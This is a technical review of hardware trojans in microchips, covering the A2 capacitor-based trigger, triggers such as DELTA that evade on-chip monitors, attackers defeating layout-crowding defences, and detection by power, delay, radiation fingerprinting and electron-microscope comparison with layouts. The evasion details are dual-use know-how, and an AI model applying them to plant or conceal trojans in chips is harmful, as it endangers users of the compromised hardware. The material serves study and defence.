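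### What the fabricated chip did

Yang and colleagues had to make a chip to find out whether A2 worked. Simulators for digital logic don't model the charge on a capacitor, and those that do are too slow to simulate a whole processor for thousands of clock cycles. According to the team's slides, the foundry delivered 100 chips after three months, at $5,000 to $10,000 per square millimetre of design.

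They tested ten of the chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. On every chip and at every temperature, both the one-stage and the two-stage trojan changed their target bits. A separate copy of the trigger, connected directly to the chip's pins, allowed them to count how many toggles it needed:

| Toggles per second | Toggles needed, measured mean | Toggles needed, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 7.4 | 7 |
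| 34.3 million | 8.4 | 8 |
| 10.9 million | 11.6 | 10 |

At the lowest of these rates, the trigger did not fire at all on two of the ten chips. The close match with the simulation matters because an attacker usually can't make a test chip first. A second version of the trigger used transistors with thicker insulation. It took up about two cells, but it leaked less and still fired at 1.9 million toggles per second. After the toggling stopped, the first version stayed active for about 1 microsecond and the second for about 5.

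Yang and colleagues ran five benchmark programs at all six temperatures to see whether normal software would trigger either trojan. The programs did basic mathematics, found shortest paths, computed Fourier transforms and hashes, and searched text. Neither trojan fired. The slides give a toggle rate of 0.0002 for the victim wire in a program with many divisions. If that is the rate per clock cycle, the wire toggles on average once every 5,000 cycles, or about every 21 microseconds, and the capacitor empties long before the next toggle.

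Five programs are a small sample, and the researchers had picked the wire because such programs rarely use it. The experiment did not cover factory tests that shift artificial patterns through a chip's registers, which can toggle wires that software does not. A tester who set off the trojan by accident might still not notice, since most programs run the same way with or without supervisor rights.

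### Power and delay

The processor drew between 16.6 and 23.7 milliwatts while running the five programs, and the readings varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction. Yang and colleagues could not measure the trigger's power consumption, so they simulated it. At the highest toggle rate their attack program could produce, the smaller trigger used 0.5 microwatts, a sixth of the variation and roughly one forty-thousandth of the processor's total. The version with thicker insulation used 0.0053 microwatts. In normal operation the victim wire hardly toggles, so both figures fall towards zero.

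A factor of six is a modest margin. An inspector who knew which wire to toggle could average many readings and might detect 0.5 microwatts on a single chip. Without that knowledge, the inspector would have to look for a much smaller effect among the differences between chips. The attack programs did not stand out either, since they drew 19.5 and 22.6 milliwatts, within the range of the benchmarks.

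The trigger also slows the victim wire, because the wire must now drive an additional circuit. In simulation, the wire's rise time went from 19.76 to 20.66 picoseconds and its fall time from 17.18 to 18.45. The paper gives the average increase as 1.2 picoseconds (these figures give 1.1) and calls this 0.33 percent of the 4-nanosecond clock period. The correct share is 0.03 percent, so the added delay is harder to detect than the misprinted figure suggests.

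### Hiding from tests or from the microscope

Dopant trojans escape ordinary imaging but have little room for a trigger that would hide them from tests. Yang and colleagues gave A2 a very selective trigger, but it adds visible shapes: a cell in a formerly empty place, a gate in the restart wire, and the metal connections between them. They thought this tradeoff favored the attacker, because every manufacturer tests its chips and hardly anyone pays to have one delayered.

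They also doubted that delayering would help much, because the extra gate looks almost like any other and their processor had about 100,000 gates. That objection is fair if the inspector searches the images for something suspicious, but an inspector with the layout file only has to notice a cell where the layout has none. Standard images of the lower layers should show such a cell without any special technique for dopants. A2 is therefore hard to detect without imaging the chip, but much easier to detect by systematically comparing images with the layout.

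An attacker can hide the trojan further by tuning it. Leakage increases with temperature, so a victim wire that toggles fairly slowly can fill the capacitor only when the chip is cold. Yang and colleagues designed their trojan to fire on every chip because they had only a few to experiment with, but an attacker can size the components so that it fires on only some chips, depending on small manufacturing differences. Someone who tested a few chips at room temperature could then find nothing, even with the right trigger program. Imaging avoids this problem because the added shapes appear on every chip made with the altered masks, whether or not the trigger works.

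### Monitors on the chip

Yang and colleagues concluded that existing defences were unlikely to find A2 and called for trusted circuits that monitor a chip while it runs. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues built such a circuit, R2D2. It counts how often a guarded wire toggles within a fixed time. If the count reaches a threshold, the circuit interrupts the processor so that the operating system can check whether a program has gained rights it should not have.

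The threshold has to be above the wire's normal activity but low enough to catch an attack. The difficulty is that an attacker's burst of toggles may begin in one window and end in the next, so that neither count is high enough. For a threshold A and a trojan that needs n toggles, Hou and colleagues give this detection rate:

- 0 if n is at most A
- n/A − 1 if n is between A and 2A
- 1 if n is at least 2A

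To be sure of catching the trojan, the designer must therefore set the threshold to n/2 or less. If a slow burst extends over many windows, the threshold must also be no higher than the number of toggles in a single window.

Using a 130-nanometre process, Hou and colleagues made a chip containing an ARM-compatible processor, a trojan modelled on A2 and the monitor. The monitor's counters needed only about 70 gates. With a window of 256 clock cycles and a threshold of 64, the monitor raised the alarm when a test program toggled the victim wire.

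This trojan was easy to catch, though, because it needed 180 toggles to fire in simulation. The A2 trigger on the 65-nanometre chip needed 7.4 on average, so a threshold of 64 would have missed it every time. Catching it reliably would require a threshold of 3. Software can change the threshold after the chip is made, and Hou and colleagues argue that a defender can tolerate false alarms because each one requires only a brief check. A threshold of 3 may be workable for a wire that signals division by zero, but it would cause frequent false alarms on a busier wire.

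The designer must also choose the right wires to guard. Hou and colleagues suggest combining several quiet wires into one signal so that a single monitor can cover them all. But an attacker who can see from the layout which wires are guarded will use another one. The researchers therefore propose connecting the monitor to many wires through switches and choosing which to guard after the chip has left the foundry, though their own chip did not include these switches. The foundry could also disable the monitor, so they recommend test programs that toggle guarded wires on purpose and check that the alarm goes off at the right moment.

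### Triggers that avoid the monitor

R2D2 relies on the victim wire toggling fast. *DELTA* (Gupta, Desai and colleagues, 2022) describes a trigger that doesn't need this. Pulses from the chip's clock charge the capacitor, but only while the victim wire is at 1. The attacker's program has to hold the wire at 1 for longer than normal software would, which in one simulated configuration meant just under 400 nanoseconds, or 40 clock cycles. A toggle counter would count almost no toggles on that wire. The attacker can also choose from many more wires, because the wire doesn't have to be one that rarely toggles.

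Gupta and colleagues simulated a second defence, BIAS, which uses built-in test circuits to make a suspicious wire oscillate at high speed and then compares the chip's state with the expected one. BIAS could detect one version of DELTA in five of six cases when the trojan took its pulses from the main clock. A version with an extra path for draining the capacitor escaped detection in all six cases, and both versions escaped when they used a delayed copy of the clock.

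DELTA's drawback is its size, 29 or 32 transistors compared with 7 to 11 for the A2 trigger. In simulation at 500 megahertz, its two versions consumed 17 and 2 microwatts. The 17-microwatt figure is well above the 3-microwatt variation that Yang and colleagues measured on their processor. Nobody has reported a fabricated DELTA, and the design has to balance very small leakage currents in a 16-nanometre process, so its real behaviour could differ from the simulation.

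Other designs change what the capacitor responds to. According to Gupta and colleagues, the trigger in *Large Delay Analog Trojans* charges from a tiny leakage current, slowly enough to fire only after testing is over. *SenTrojan* (2026) applies the idea to analog sensors. The attacker activates it with an external physical signal, without access to the software.

### Searching a circuit for capacitors

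Digital logic has little use for large capacitors except to steady the power supply, so a capacitor connected to the logic is a possible sign of a trojan. In *When Capacitors Attack*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2019) defined and formally modeled a class of "charge-domain Trojans", which exploit stored charge or the electrical coupling between wires. They inserted several variants into the design of a small microcontroller, and their software detected them by tracing how information could flow through the circuit.

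According to Bidmeshki and colleagues, the software of Guo and colleagues first selects capacitors above a certain size, then looks for the arrangement used in A2, and finally checks whether a user can control the switches. Bidmeshki and colleagues simulated five other arrangements. In one, toggling drains a capacitor that is normally full. Another splits the large capacitor into several small ones, each below the size limit. A third does the same but fills the small capacitors from different wires in turn, which could also keep each wire below an R2D2 threshold. All five worked as triggers, including two that Guo and colleagues had classified as harmless. Bidmeshki and colleagues concluded that the search would miss all of them. An older method, which tracks information through individual transistors without assuming a particular arrangement, can find such circuits but may also flag harmless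 ones.

*SPICED* (2024) uses a language model to look for A2 and DELTA triggers in the netlists of analog circuits before fabrication. Like the other searches, it needs a description of the circuit that already contains the trojan. It can therefore catch a trojan inserted by a dishonest design house, but a foundry makes its changes after the customer last checks the files. To use such software against a foundry, an inspector would first have to reconstruct the circuit from images of the finished chip, and comparing those images with the layout would already reveal the extra cell.

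### Leaving the attacker no room

A2 needs empty space on the chip. Designers usually fill only 60 to 80 percent of the area with logic cells, because the wires between the cells need room. Layout software puts filler cells into the gaps, and an attacker can remove those without affecting the circuit. The chip that Yang and colleagues attacked was 80 percent full, and they had no trouble finding space.

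Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *T-TER*, consider it infeasible to keep trojans out by filling every gap in a chip with working logic that the customer can test for missing pieces. If designers could fill a chip completely, they would already do so to save money. Previous work had filled 95 percent at most, and a two-cell trojan fits in the remaining space.

Trippel and colleagues instead protect the wires that an attacker would need to reach. They surround each one with guard wires, so the attacker must cut or move a guard wire to connect to it. A cut guard wire no longer conducts, and a moved one has a different length, which the customer can detect by sending a pulse down the wire and timing the reflection. In the lowest layers of a 45-nanometre process, a detour would lengthen the guard wire by at least 0.28 micrometres. They calculated that existing laboratory equipment could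 detect the smallest detour in any layer with 99 percent confidence after at most 24 measurements.

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) provided the method for assessing the layouts. It measures the empty space, the exposed surface of the sensitive wires and the distance between the two. The guards covered the chosen wires completely, left no place to attach A2, and raised power use and delays by less than 1 percent. These results come from layouts and simulation, and no chip was fabricated. The designer also has to know in advance which wires an attacker would want, and if most of the chip is sensitive, there is not enough room for the guards.

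In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) report on a contest that put layout defences to a harder test. Four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect the layouts of six cryptographic circuits against three attackers. The designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. Everyone used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The organisers banned filler cells and rejected any defended layout that broke a manufacturing rule or missed its timing requirements. They counted a gap as exploitable if it had at least 20 adjacent free sites, a size based on a version of A2.

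The defenders shrank the chips, added working components and shifted cells to break up the remaining gaps. In the fullest of the final layouts, cells occupied 94.6 percent of the sites. On one of the most difficult circuits, a core for the cipher CAST, the winning team eliminated every exploitable gap. The attackers still inserted a trojan that leaks data, without violating any manufacturing rules. They made room by removing unnecessary buffers and replacing oversized gates with smaller ones, then used standard layout software to rearrange the neighbouring cells.

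During the contest, the attackers tried 36 trojans against the final layouts of each of the three best teams. Knechtel and colleagues report that only one of these 108 attempts caused no violations. After the contest, the attackers improved their software, and the number rose to 18. They then repaired some of the other layouts by hand and estimated that 84 percent of the attempts could be made free of violations. Each software run took only tens of minutes, so an attacker could fit one into a foundry's schedule.

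The contest favoured the attackers in some respects. They received a list of the registers worth attacking and the timing limits of each circuit, and nobody inspected or tested a finished chip for trojans. They could also move existing cells, which the attacker in Yang and colleagues' threat model cannot do. But their trojans were digital and increased the number of cells by up to 0.5 percent, or 50 cells in a circuit of 10,000. A2 needs about two cells, so a crowded layout is even less of an obstacle to it.

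Crowding a layout can still help someone who later images the chip, because an attacker who finds no empty spot has to shrink, move or delete legitimate cells as well as add a cell and a few wires. Each change to a legitimate cell is another mismatch between the chip and the layout file.

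## Comparing chips by power, delay and radiation

Delayering would reveal A2's extra cell, but it destroys the chip. Fingerprinting leaves the chip intact, so an inspector can test the same chip that someone will use. The hard part is knowing what readings a clean chip should give, and how much a chip's readings can differ from those before it counts as suspicious.

### Measure first, then destroy

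In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007), Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed a procedure that later researchers often follow ("IC" stands for integrated circuit, or chip). The laboratory takes a few chips from a batch, runs the same tests on each and records the power use, temperature or electromagnetic radiation. It then delayers these chips, which destroys them, to confirm that they match the design. If they do, they are called golden chips, and their recordings become the fingerprint for that type of chip. The laboratory compares every remaining chip with this fingerprint statistically.

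Agrawal and colleagues tested the idea on simulated power traces of circuits for the ciphers AES and RSA. Their trojans activated at a certain time or when a certain value appeared. According to *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, the trojans ranged in size from 10 percent of the circuit down to 0.01 percent. The simulations included process variation of ±2, ±5 and ±7.5 percent.

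Becker and colleagues' rule of thumb, that the smallest detectable trojan is three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design, comes from the study by Agrawal and colleagues, which relied on simulations of small cipher circuits. Agrawal and colleagues warned that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how such chips are designed. Large processors now have tens of billions of transistors. In a chip with ten billion, a trojan making up 0.01 percent of the design, the lower end of the rule's range, would have a million transistors.

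### What averaging removes

Suppose that chip i runs the same test many times. Its power use at moment t of repeat j is then the sum of four parts:

x_ij(t) = s(t) + p_i(t) + n_ij(t) + h_i(t)

Here s is the power the design should use, and p_i is the effect of process variation, which differs between chips but is constant for any one chip. The measurement noise, n_ij, changes with each measurement. The trojan contributes h_i, which is zero on a clean chip.

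Averaging N repeats reduces the noise by a factor of √N if the errors are independent. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the sum of the errors has a variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves a standard deviation of σ/√N. Averaging doesn't change the other three parts, which are the same in every repeat. It also doesn't remove slow drifts in temperature or supply voltage, which affect many repeats in the same way.

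Suppose a chip design uses 20 milliwatts on average during a test, with a standard deviation of 0.4 milliwatts between clean chips. A single measurement has 0.2 milliwatts of noise, and a trojan adds 0.02 milliwatts, or 0.1 percent of the average.

| Repeats | Noise after averaging (mW) | Process variation (mW) | Combined (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.4005 |
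| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.4000 |

After 10,000 repeats the noise is a tenth of the trojan's contribution, but the process variation, which more repeats would not reduce, is 20 times that contribution. An inspector who rejects every chip more than three standard deviations above the average would reject 0.135 percent of the clean chips and 0.159 percent of those with the trojan.

Agrawal and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the whole trace instead of a single total. Process variation affects the moments of a trace together. For example, a chip with slightly leaky transistors uses more power throughout the test. A statistical method called the Karhunen-Loève expansion finds the patterns in which the traces of clean chips vary. The inspector can then look for a trojan in the remaining patterns, in which clean chips hardly differ.

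The simplest version of this is to subtract the power used in one half of a test from the power used in the other. Suppose the chip uses 20 milliwatts in each half of the example test, and the trojan draws its 0.02 milliwatts only in the second half. The subtraction cancels most of the process variation. If the difference still varies by 0.004 milliwatts between clean chips, and the inspector repeats each half 10,000 times, the combined standard deviation is 0.0049 milliwatts. The trojan now shifts the result by about four standard deviations, and the same rejection rule catches 86 percent of the infected chips. With a trojan a tenth as large, it would catch about 0.5 percent, and unlimited repeats would raise this only to 0.6 percent. Process variation still limits how small a trojan the test can detect, but that limit is a hundred times lower than before.

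An inspector can also change the clock speed. In simplified form, a chip's power use is

P = E × f + I_leak × VDD

where E is the energy used for switching in each clock cycle, f is the clock frequency, I_leak is the leakage current and VDD is the supply voltage. Only the switching part depends on the frequency, so measurements at two speeds separate it from the leakage. This is useful because a dormant trojan switches very little, and leakage may be most of what it adds.

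### Delay along individual paths

A trojan too small to noticeably affect the total power may still slow a single signal path. A year after the power study, Jin and Makris simulated detection by path delay in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, using a DES cipher circuit about as large as 3,147 simple gates. They applied 163 test patterns and recorded the delay at each of the 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. They simulated 990 clean chips and 800 with trojans, and varied the delays by up to 7.5 percent in either direction.

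For each output, they reduced the 163 delays to three numbers and plotted every clean chip as a point in three dimensions. The smallest convex shape around these points became the boundary for clean chips. A chip was suspicious if its point lay far outside at least one of the 64 boundaries.

Three of the four trojans were comparators of about four gates each, or 0.13 percent of the circuit, placed near the input, in the middle or near the output. Each added a gate to a signal path, and Jin and Makris detected every chip with one of these trojans. The fourth, a counter of about 24 gates, was connected to a signal but did not interrupt it. Despite its size, it was harder to detect because it slowed the signal only by adding a little electrical load. Jin and Makris concluded that the method needed further development for trojans of this kind. They used all the clean chips to draw the boundaries,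 so the experiment provides much better evidence about detection than about false alarms.

Like the counter, A2's trigger only adds a load to the victim wire. Its payload, like the comparators, adds a gate to a signal path, but that path is the restart wire, which a test of ordinary data paths might not cover.

### When every chip carries the trojan

A trojan in the masks is in every chip, including the few that the laboratory destroys. If delayering reveals it, the laboratory can reject the whole batch without using fingerprints. If delayering misses it, the recordings of infected chips become the reference. In the formula above, the reference then contains h as well as s, so comparing it with another infected chip cancels the trojan's contribution.

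A fingerprint is therefore only as reliable as the inspection of the chips used to make it. A laboratory that skipped passive voltage contrast, for example, could certify chips with a dopant trojan as golden, and other chips with the same trojan would then match the fingerprint.

To find a trojan that all the chips share, the inspector needs a reference other than the chips themselves, such as a simulation. Ismari, Lamech and colleagues (2016), whose work the UNM slides describe, average the delay of each path over many chips and compare the result with a simulation of the design. Averaging over M chips reduces random process variation by a factor of √M, while a delay that a trojan causes in all of them remains.

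But averaging does not correct errors in the simulation. In the earlier power example, averaging over 10,000 chips would reduce the process variation from 0.4 to 0.004 milliwatts, well below the trojan's 0.02. A simulation that was wrong by one percent would be off by 0.2 milliwatts, ten times the size of the trojan. Ismari and colleagues calibrate the measurements to reduce such mismatches. They also need a circuit on the chip that measures delays in steps of about 25 picoseconds, and the foundry makes that circuit too. A positive result would show that something is wrong with the production run, but the test could miss a trojan that is in only a few chips.

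Another approach compares different parts of the same chip. A trojan sits in one place and draws most of its current from the nearest supply connections, whereas much of the process variation affects neighbouring regions similarly. Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues (2010) tested this on 45 chips made in IBM's 65-nanometre process. Each chip had four supply connections and an array of 4,000 cells in which the researchers could imitate a trojan by switching on a small extra current.

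The team measured the steady current through each connection while the circuit was not switching, then plotted the currents in pairs. On clean chips, the two currents rose and fell together, so the points lay close to a line. Chips more than three standard deviations from the line counted as suspicious. The team imitated trojans at nine locations with currents from 8 to 62 microamperes, and took 4,050 measurements with a trojan and 45 without.

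The power grid's resistance also varied from chip to chip, which scattered the points. The researchers corrected for this with calibration circuits under the four connections and then detected more of the trojans. Differences in leakage between regions of the same chip still reduced the sensitivity.

Four connections make six pairs to check. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a clean chip has a 0.27 percent chance of falling outside the limits in any one pair, and at most about a 1.6 percent chance of doing so in at least one of the six. A buyer who tested 1,000 clean chips could expect up to 16 false alarms.

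These were real chips, but the trojans were adjustable currents rather than working circuits. The researchers still had a golden reference, since they drew the lines from the same chips with all the trojans switched off. In an ordinary design, different regions contain different circuits, so the inspector must first learn how the regions' currents should relate.

### Radiation and impedance

A power measurement usually covers the whole chip, but a small probe held above the surface picks up electromagnetic radiation more strongly from one area. This reduces the interference from unrelated gates that can hide a trojan's signal. The result depends on where the inspector places the probe, and many trojans radiate very little until they are triggered.

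Impedance measurements partly avoid the problem of dormant trojans. Impedance is a circuit's resistance to alternating current, and it varies with frequency. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) explains that the network supplying a chip with power includes the circuit board, the package and the silicon, and that each part affects the impedance at particular frequencies. A change in the silicon should therefore alter the impedance at some frequencies, even if the added circuit is idle. Mosavirik, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues use this principle in *Silicon Echoes* (2023) to search for trojans and other tampering without opening the chip.

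Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, aimed a radio signal at the chip and recorded its reflection, which changes as switching transistors alter the chip's impedance. They used one device to learn what a clean design looked like and tested nine others. They detected dormant trojans in every measurement that contained one and raised no false alarms on clean designs. Testing on separate devices makes this stronger evidence than an experiment on a single chip, but nine devices are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. If one clean device in four gave a false alarm, a test of nine would still produce none about 7.5 percent of the time.

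### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent experiments use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture. Researchers can load a design onto an FPGA with and without a trojan, which saves the cost of making two versions of a chip. The measurements come from real silicon, but the trojan is a change to the configuration rather than one made by a foundry. If both versions run on the same FPGA, the experiment also leaves out the process variation that limits fingerprinting in practice.

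The best detection figures come from *Adversarial Attack Resilient ML-Assisted Golden Free Approach for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), by researchers at Wright State University and Middle Tennessee State University. They spread 32 ring oscillators across each FPGA. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates that switches continuously, and it slows down when a nearby circuit draws current and lowers the supply voltage. Without using a golden chip, software scaled each chip's readings to remove chip-wide differences, grouped them, and trained a classifier on the clearest cases.

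The classifier was 99.05 percent accurate and missed no trojans, so all its errors were false alarms. If half of the samples were clean, as the makeup of the dataset suggests, it wrongly flagged about 1.9 percent of the clean ones.

These numbers overstate what an inspector could achieve. The "clean" readings came from FPGAs that contained the same trojans in a dormant state, so the classifier learned to tell active trojans from dormant ones, whereas an inspector needs to tell a dormant trojan from no trojan. The dataset lists 18 chips, but the equipment description mentions three FPGA boards. Three boards, each tested with three sizes of trojan in two states, would give 18 combinations. If the 18 chips were counted this way, the process variation came from only three physical chips.

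*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* describes a method that depends on the trojan activating during measurement. It records one chip's radiation during many encryptions and checks whether the recordings fall into two distinct groups. In one test with 1,000 inputs, the trojan activated about halfway through, and the recordings from before and after activation separated clearly. All four trojans tested were digital, and the researchers triggered them deliberately.

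The method treats a chip as suspicious only if at least about 20 percent of its recordings show abnormal behaviour. The researchers state that a triggered trojan may be active in only 2 to 5 percent of recordings, so the method would clear such a chip. It would also clear a chip whose trojan was never triggered during the test, which is what a foundry attacker would aim for.

For trojans that are always active, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) analyses the same radiation over shorter and longer time windows. In a clean AES circuit, the statistical pattern changed with window length and from one run to the next. With a trojan that continuously leaked the key, the pattern stayed complex at every window length and varied little between runs. A 101-gate ring oscillator stood out in short windows but less so in longer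 ones.

The experiment ran on one type of FPGA board, and Tahghigh and Salmani describe trends without giving detection or false-alarm rates. The method needs no golden chip to compute its statistics, but an inspector still has to decide which values are normal for a new design. In the experiment, a clean version of the same circuit provided that baseline.

*ChipletQuake* (2025) uses a sensor on one piece of silicon to measure the impedance of the power network it shares with a neighbouring piece. With 500 recordings per set, the method distinguished an AES circuit containing a key-leaking trojan from a clean one. Two sets of recordings of the clean circuit served as a control. The test compared only two configurations, so it does not show how often the method would misjudge an unknown chip.

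### What carries over to dopant and analog trojans

Most of the trojans in these experiments had dozens of gates or more, and many were switching during the measurement. The 2026 classifier study excludes dopant and analog trojans. The comparators Jin and Makris used were tiny but were directly in the signal paths under test.

A2 adds a cell and a gate to a processor of about 100,000 gates, or roughly 0.002 percent, which is a fifth of the smallest share that Agrawal and colleagues simulated. The weakest current in the experiment on 45 chips was 8 microamperes at 0.9 volts, or 7.2 microwatts. A2's smaller trigger consumes at most about a fourteenth of that, even while an attack program is running. Impedance measurements look more promising in principle because A2 connects a capacitor to the circuit whether or not anyone triggers the trojan. But Nguyen and colleagues' result doesn't show whether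 such a small change would be visible, and a test on fabricated A2 chips would be more informative than another FPGA experiment.

A dopant trojan may still change how much a chip switches. In the weakened random number generator, the flip-flops stuck at constant values reduce switching further along the circuit, and comparison with a fingerprint from chips known to have correct dopants might reveal the difference. Nobody has measured this difference on a real chip.

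The power-leak trojan gives an inspector more to measure, because it draws a steady current for certain inputs. An inspector could stop the clock while applying such an input and compare the current in different regions, much as Aarestad and colleagues did. But an inspector who does not know which gates the attacker altered would have to try many inputs and pick out one gate's current from the leakage of all the others.

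An attacker can also design a trojan to pass these tests. The 2026 classifier study describes a foundry that builds its own model of the detector and adjusts the trojan's size and switching until the model classifies the chip as clean.

### Testing the chip that will be used

Despite these limits, fingerprinting has an advantage over delayering, because a chip that passes the test can go into service. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring the power use of every incoming chip, because detailed forensic examination takes days to weeks per device and is therefore practical only for small samples. Their software learns from recordings of normal microcontrollers and flags devices that behave differently, which the laboratory can then quarantine or examine more closely. It needs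 no examples of tampered devices, but it does need trusted normal ones.

Comparing chips by power, delay and radiation should work best when the difference is large, as when someone has replaced the whole chip with another model. It can also help show that an intact chip came from the same masks as the ones a laboratory has delayered, since a chip from different masks may have a different fingerprint. Investigators would still have to find the cause of any alarm, and *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) points out that side-channel readings give only a rough location, especially on large chips with many power domains.

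A chip already in service poses a further problem because transistors slow down with age. Shey, Karimi and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation-Based Design Fingerprinting for Robust IC Fraud Detection*, developed fingerprints that take ageing into account along with process variation and noise. They could tell altered circuits from originals with more than 96 percent accuracy after up to seven years of ageing, provided the attacker had altered at least 2.5 percent of the gates, which would be 250,000 gates on a chip of ten million.

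## Comparing electron-microscope images with the layout: a test on four chips

Fingerprinting starts from a few chips that a laboratory has opened and found clean. How reliable that finding is depends on how often the laboratory overlooks a change. Puschner and colleagues measured this in a blind test in 2023. Their "red team" made 40 small changes, ten for each of four chips. Their "blue team", which did not know where the changes were, photographed the chips with a scanning electron microscope, compared the pictures with the layout files, and found 37 of the changes.

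The chips came from 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre processes. The number stands roughly for the smallest structure that a process can reliably produce.

### Changing the layout instead of the chip

Thorben Moos, a member of the red team, had designed the chips for his doctoral research and had them made. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, he changed the layout files rather than the chips because nobody can add a cell to a finished chip. Where a chip contained a NAND gate, for example, the altered file might list a NOR gate of the same size. The blue team received the real chip and the altered file.

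Changing the layout file is a fair stand-in for inserting a trojan because the comparison only detects mismatches between the file and the chip. If a customer had ordered the NOR gate and the foundry had built a NAND gate, the blue team would have had the same file and the same chip. Moos imitated added cells in a similar way, by listing some of the chip's logic cells as filler cells in the file, so the chip seemed to contain logic that the customer had not ordered.

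Each chip had four added cells and six replaced ones. An early slide from the team's talk swaps the two numbers, but the talk's results table gives four and six. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the record of the published dataset by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, matches the table.

The red team's changes served no purpose, whereas a working trojan often needs several cells and some new wiring, which would give an inspector more chances to notice it. A real trojan could also be harder to notice, because the red team chose its changes at random, while an attacker could pick a replacement that closely resembles the original cell. The test therefore measures only how well a laboratory finds arbitrary changes.

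### From a packaged chip to a picture of each cell

The blue team worked from the back of the chip because reaching the transistors from the top requires removing every metal layer. It cut into the chip with a computer-controlled milling machine, then etched away silicon with choline hydroxide, a strong base, to expose the lowest layer of the circuit. This takes less work than removing the layers one by one, but it still destroys the chip.

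An electron microscope can photograph only a tiny area at a time, so the full picture of the 65-nanometre chip consists of 4,225 images, each overlapping its neighbours by 10 percent. Stitching software uses the overlaps to work out how the images fit together. Matching only neighbouring pairs can leave errors, so better methods adjust many images together, according to *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026).

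The blue team then had to lay the layout over the picture. A view from the back is a mirror image, and it may also be rotated. Correcting for this was not enough, because stitching errors had distorted the rectangular chip into a slight trapezoid. The team therefore used a perspective transformation, which moves a point (x, y) in the layout to (x′, y′) in the picture:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

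y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

The formulas contain eight unknown numbers, a to h. Each corner of the chip gives two equations, one for each coordinate, so the four corners are enough to determine all eight.

Small local errors remain. On the 28-nanometre chip, where the average cell covers 0.66 square micrometres, an error of half a micrometre would put much of the frame on a neighbouring cell. The instructions for emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software that the team published, describe a manual correction. The operator notes how far the layout's outlines are from the visible cells in about every fifth image, and the software estimates the correction for the images in between. It can then cut out a separate picture of each cell.

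### Finding added and replaced cells

Filler cells contain essentially no circuitry, so they normally have no vias. To find added cells, the software searched every supposed filler cell for vias. It reduced the noise in the image, kept the brightest pixels and looked for round spots of the right size with enough contrast. Any filler cell with vias counted as suspicious.

For replaced cells, the team used template matching. The software takes the first copy of each cell type as a template and compares every other cell with the same label to it. It slides one picture over the other to find the best fit, which it measures by the correlation between their pixels:

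r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the two pictures, and ā and b̄ are the average brightnesses. Identical pictures have a correlation of 1. The software flags the cell if the correlation falls below a chosen threshold.

An invented example shows why that threshold is hard to choose. Suppose a picture has 2,000 pixels and shows 16 vias, each of 12 bright pixels, on a dark background. If a replacement cell has one via in a different place, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.93. Random noise of only about 8 percent of the difference in brightness between a via and the background can lower the correlation between two intact copies by the same amount. The software would therefore raise false alarms on noisy pictures if the threshold were 0.95, and miss the replacement in clean pictures if it were 0.90.

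When ordinary template matching could not tell similar cells apart, the team reduced each picture to a mask showing only the vias and compared the masks. Using masks removes some irrelevant differences in brightness, but the comparison depends on finding the vias correctly.

Because the templates come from the chip itself, the inspector does not need to know what each cell should look like inside. The software uses only the outline and label of each cell in the layout file. But if an attacker had altered every copy of a cell in the same way, the copies would still match each other. A cell type that occurs only once has no other copy to be compared with, and the 28-nanometre chip has a type of buffer with only one copy. Dorschel and colleagues describe another group's method that avoids this weakness by deriving the templates from the layout file, but it requires the detailed drawings of the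 cells.

### What the blue team found

The results were very good on the three older processes and clearly worse at 28 nanometres:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells compared | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
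| False alarms, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found all 16 added cells with only 21 false alarms. This is encouraging for detecting A2, whose trigger sits in a space that was empty in the original layout. The trigger's transistors need contacts, so a search for vias in filler cells should flag it, although none of the four chips contained an analog trojan.

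Replaced cells are harder to find because the inspector has to distinguish one pattern of vias from another. The team found all 18 on the three older chips, but with so few cells, a method that missed 15 percent of such replacements would still find all of them about 5 percent of the time. At 28 nanometres, the team found three out of six. This shows that the method can miss replacements at this size, but it is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent.

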